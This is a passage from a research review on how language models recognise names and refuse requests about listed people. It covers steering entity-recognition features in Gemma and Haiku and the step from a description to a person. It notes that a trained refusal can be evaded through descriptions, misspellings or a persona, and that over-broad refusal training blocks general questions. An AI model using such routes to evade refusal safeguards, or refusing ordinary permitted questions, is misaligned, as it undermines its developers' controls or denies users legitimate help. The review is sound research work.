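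To test whether these features affect the reply, the researchers changed them in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model greatly reduced refusals, and boosting the "known" feature reduced them slightly. For comparison, the researchers boosted ten random features by the same amount. They could also make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player, or make up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it would normally decline to discuss.

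The boosts were large, about twice the size of the activation, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger boosts also didn't always produce refusals. As the researchers increased the boost for a question about the player Leo Barnhorst, Gemma first gave a birthplace, then declined, and at still higher settings called him a soccer player and changed his surname to Barnhart. The features clearly influence refusal, but the near-100% figure was measured with a strong boost in a small model, so it doesn't show how reliably the model declines without one.

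Boosting the "unknown" feature also made later parts of the network, including those that normally retrieve facts about a name, attend less to the name. The same signal can therefore make a model decline to answer and weaken its recall of the facts. Finding both a refusal and weaker recall after refusal training would not prove that the training erased anything.

Ferrando and colleagues call this a "knowledge refusal" because the stated reason is a lack of information, not safety. They found the features with tools trained on the base model, but the features affected refusals that only the chat model had learned to make. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

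Refusal tuning about a listed person might do the same. If the training answer is "I do not know the answer", as in Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model could easily learn to give it by treating the name as unfamiliar. It would then decline when the question contains "Stephen King" but might not when the question only describes him. Training on "I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the name is different, because the model has to recognise the person to print the name. This is a guess based on the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who did not study this kind of refusal tuning.

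### Declining by default

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default when asked about a name. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarises the finding that features for a known name suppress this refusal. The model initially treats a name as unfamiliar, which supports the refusal. When it recognises Michael Jordan, features for him switch off both the "unknown name" signal and the refusal that depends on it. Changing these features by hand can make Haiku claim knowledge it lacks or deny knowledge it has.

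The arrangement can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact. Haiku once credited a researcher with a paper that other people had written, apparently because recognising the researcher's name switched off the default. Something similar could explain the false biographies that people complain about. Brian Hood's name appeared in accounts of a real bribery case, so ChatGPT may have recognised it well enough to answer without having reliably learned his part in the case. This remains speculation without access to ChatGPT's activations. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026) examines the general problem in four Polish models, testing whether a signal of familiarity also indicates how accurate the answers are.

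Training a model to refuse questions about a famous person has to work against this arrangement, because the familiar name switches off the default refusal and the training must make that same name trigger one. If the person is obscure, the model may refuse by default, without being trained to. A model asked about Nora Velbrick might decline because it does not recognise her name, and a tester who counts refusals would wrongly attribute this one to the list. Comparing the model with an untreated copy, as the suppression score does for recovery, would reveal the mistake.

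Misspellings also make refusals hard to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues show "Michael Jordan" activating the "known" feature and "Michael Joordan" activating the "unknown" one, though a single example doesn't show how often misspellings have this effect. If a model declines to discuss "Norah Velbrik", it may have recognised her and applied the refusal, or it may have recognised nobody. The reply is the same in both cases, but a refusal that comes from unfamiliarity could disappear as soon as the user adds her town, because the model then has another way to work out who she is.

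The evidence for names in another script is even more limited. The forum post compared three known names with three invented ones in Arabic, using the base version of the smaller Gemma model. The next-word predictions differed between the known and invented names in each pair. The facts did not always match the English ones. In Arabic, for example, the model's top prediction for the Eiffel Tower's location was Dubai. Switching off the features that were active for Michael Jordan in English considerably lowered the model's prediction of "basketball". Switching off the same number of random features had about the same effect, so the experiment did not locate the features responsible for recognising him. The model also showed no default of declining to answer, as expected of a model without chat training.

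### From a description to a person

Ferrando and colleagues read the activations at the end of a name. "The mayor of Tarn Hollow" names the town but not the person, so the model must first identify the person from the description. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this step with unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it with Yoko Ono, a model has to identify John Lennon from the song, because the sentence does not mention him.

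Biran and colleagues copied the activation at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that leads a model to describe what the activation represents. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the indirect reference as resolved. They repeated this from every layer to find the earliest one that worked, and used the same method at the end of the sentence to look for Yoko Ono.

The table shows the results for the six models. The layers are averages over the cases where the method found John Lennon or his equivalent, in sentences the model completed correctly and incorrectly.

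| Model | Layers in total | Resolved, correct answers | Average layer | Resolved, wrong answers | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 48% | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 57% | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 78% | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 61% | 6.3 |

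Models usually resolve the description early, in the first third or so of their layers. The second fact, such as the name of Lennon's wife, appears later, at the end of the sentence in the middle and upper layers. The paper's title refers to this second hop, which may start so late that the remaining layers don't hold the fact the model needs. Four of the six models resolved the description later when their final answer was wrong, and the other two resolved it slightly earlier. When the researchers fed activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers became correct for at least one choice of layers. They tried every combination, so this is an upper limit and not a practical repair.

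Early resolution makes it more plausible that a refusal can cover descriptions of a person. Llama 3 8B has typically identified the person by layer 9 of 32, which leaves more than 20 layers for a refusal signal to form. Zhong and Li made a closely related Llama model refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction at layer 14. But a trained refusal might depend on activations from the first few layers, which still mainly represent the words of the name. It would then miss a description that the model doesn't resolve until layer 12.

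The method found the person in only 41% to 78% of cases. Biran and colleagues regard such figures as lower bounds, since an activation may represent John Lennon in a form that their prompt does not bring out. The model may also sometimes reach the answer without representing the person at all, in which case nothing would trigger a refusal attached to Lennon. Biran and colleagues removed sentences that the model could complete from only part of the clue, but they acknowledge that there are probably other ways it can bypass the person.

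The selection of sentences also favoured the models, because Biran and colleagues used only cases in which the model could name the performer when asked directly. Many models would be unable to name the mayor of a small town, so the figures don't show how they would handle her.

A direct question could draw on a fact in the model's earlier layers, while a multi-hop question has to find it in the later ones. This may help explain why Choi and colleagues' "I don't know" training affected multi-hop questions so much less than direct ones. If the training mainly changed the earlier layers, multi-hop questions could still find the fact in the later ones. Choi and colleagues' facts and Biran and colleagues' sentences came from the same kind of source, but neither group ran the two measurements together.

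### Where the chain can break

A model refuses a request about a listed person only if every step between reading the text and producing the reply works, and the evidence for these steps comes from quite different kinds of material.

| Link | Closest evidence | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The model registers a name as familiar | Ferrando and colleagues | Players, films, cities and songs |
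| A description leads to a person | Biran and colleagues | Two-step facts from Wikidata |
| One signal covers a person's name and aliases | Mahmood and colleagues | Listed musicians, with recovery measured and not refusals |
| Training connects a name to a refusal | Liu and colleagues | Listed people, from replies only |
| A direction produces the refusal | Arditi and colleagues | Harmful requests |
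| A persona can block the refusal | Zhong and Li | Harmful requests |

Researchers have shown that training can make a model refuse requests about listed people, and that intervening on one person's signature can reduce recovery through aliases. The claim that these refusals depend on the direction Arditi and colleagues found is inferred from results on harmful requests. There is good evidence that unfamiliar names lead models to decline, but it concerns people the model knows too little about, which is nearly the opposite of a famous person on a list.

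Xiang and colleagues' work on invented authors comes closest to connecting refusal directions with how models recognise a person. They took the typical change that refusal training made to activations on questions about other authors, reversed it, and recovered much of what the training had suppressed. Part of the change was therefore not specific to one author, as one would expect if refusals about many people shared a direction. That part could also be a general tendency to say "I'm not sure" that the training had spread too widely. The experiment did not compare the change with the refusal direction for harmful requests.

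Suppose a shared direction does exist. It still wouldn't make the refusal follow the person, because the direction takes effect only when something activates it. If the model recognises the person with probability *p*, and refuses with probability *q* once it has, the share of requests it refuses for that reason is:

coverage = p × q

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises a person from 98% of requests that give the full name (p = 0.98) and 60% of those that give a description (p = 0.60), and that it refuses 90% of the requests in which it recognises them (q = 0.90). It then refuses 88% of requests with the name and 54% of those with a description. A developer who tests only the name would see a minor weakness in the refusing step. Perfecting that step would raise refusals to 98% for the name but only 60% for descriptions, because the model would still not recognise the person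 in the other 40%. Pushing every request towards refusal would block some of that 40%, but it would also block the general questions that García-Ferrero and colleagues' model stopped answering.
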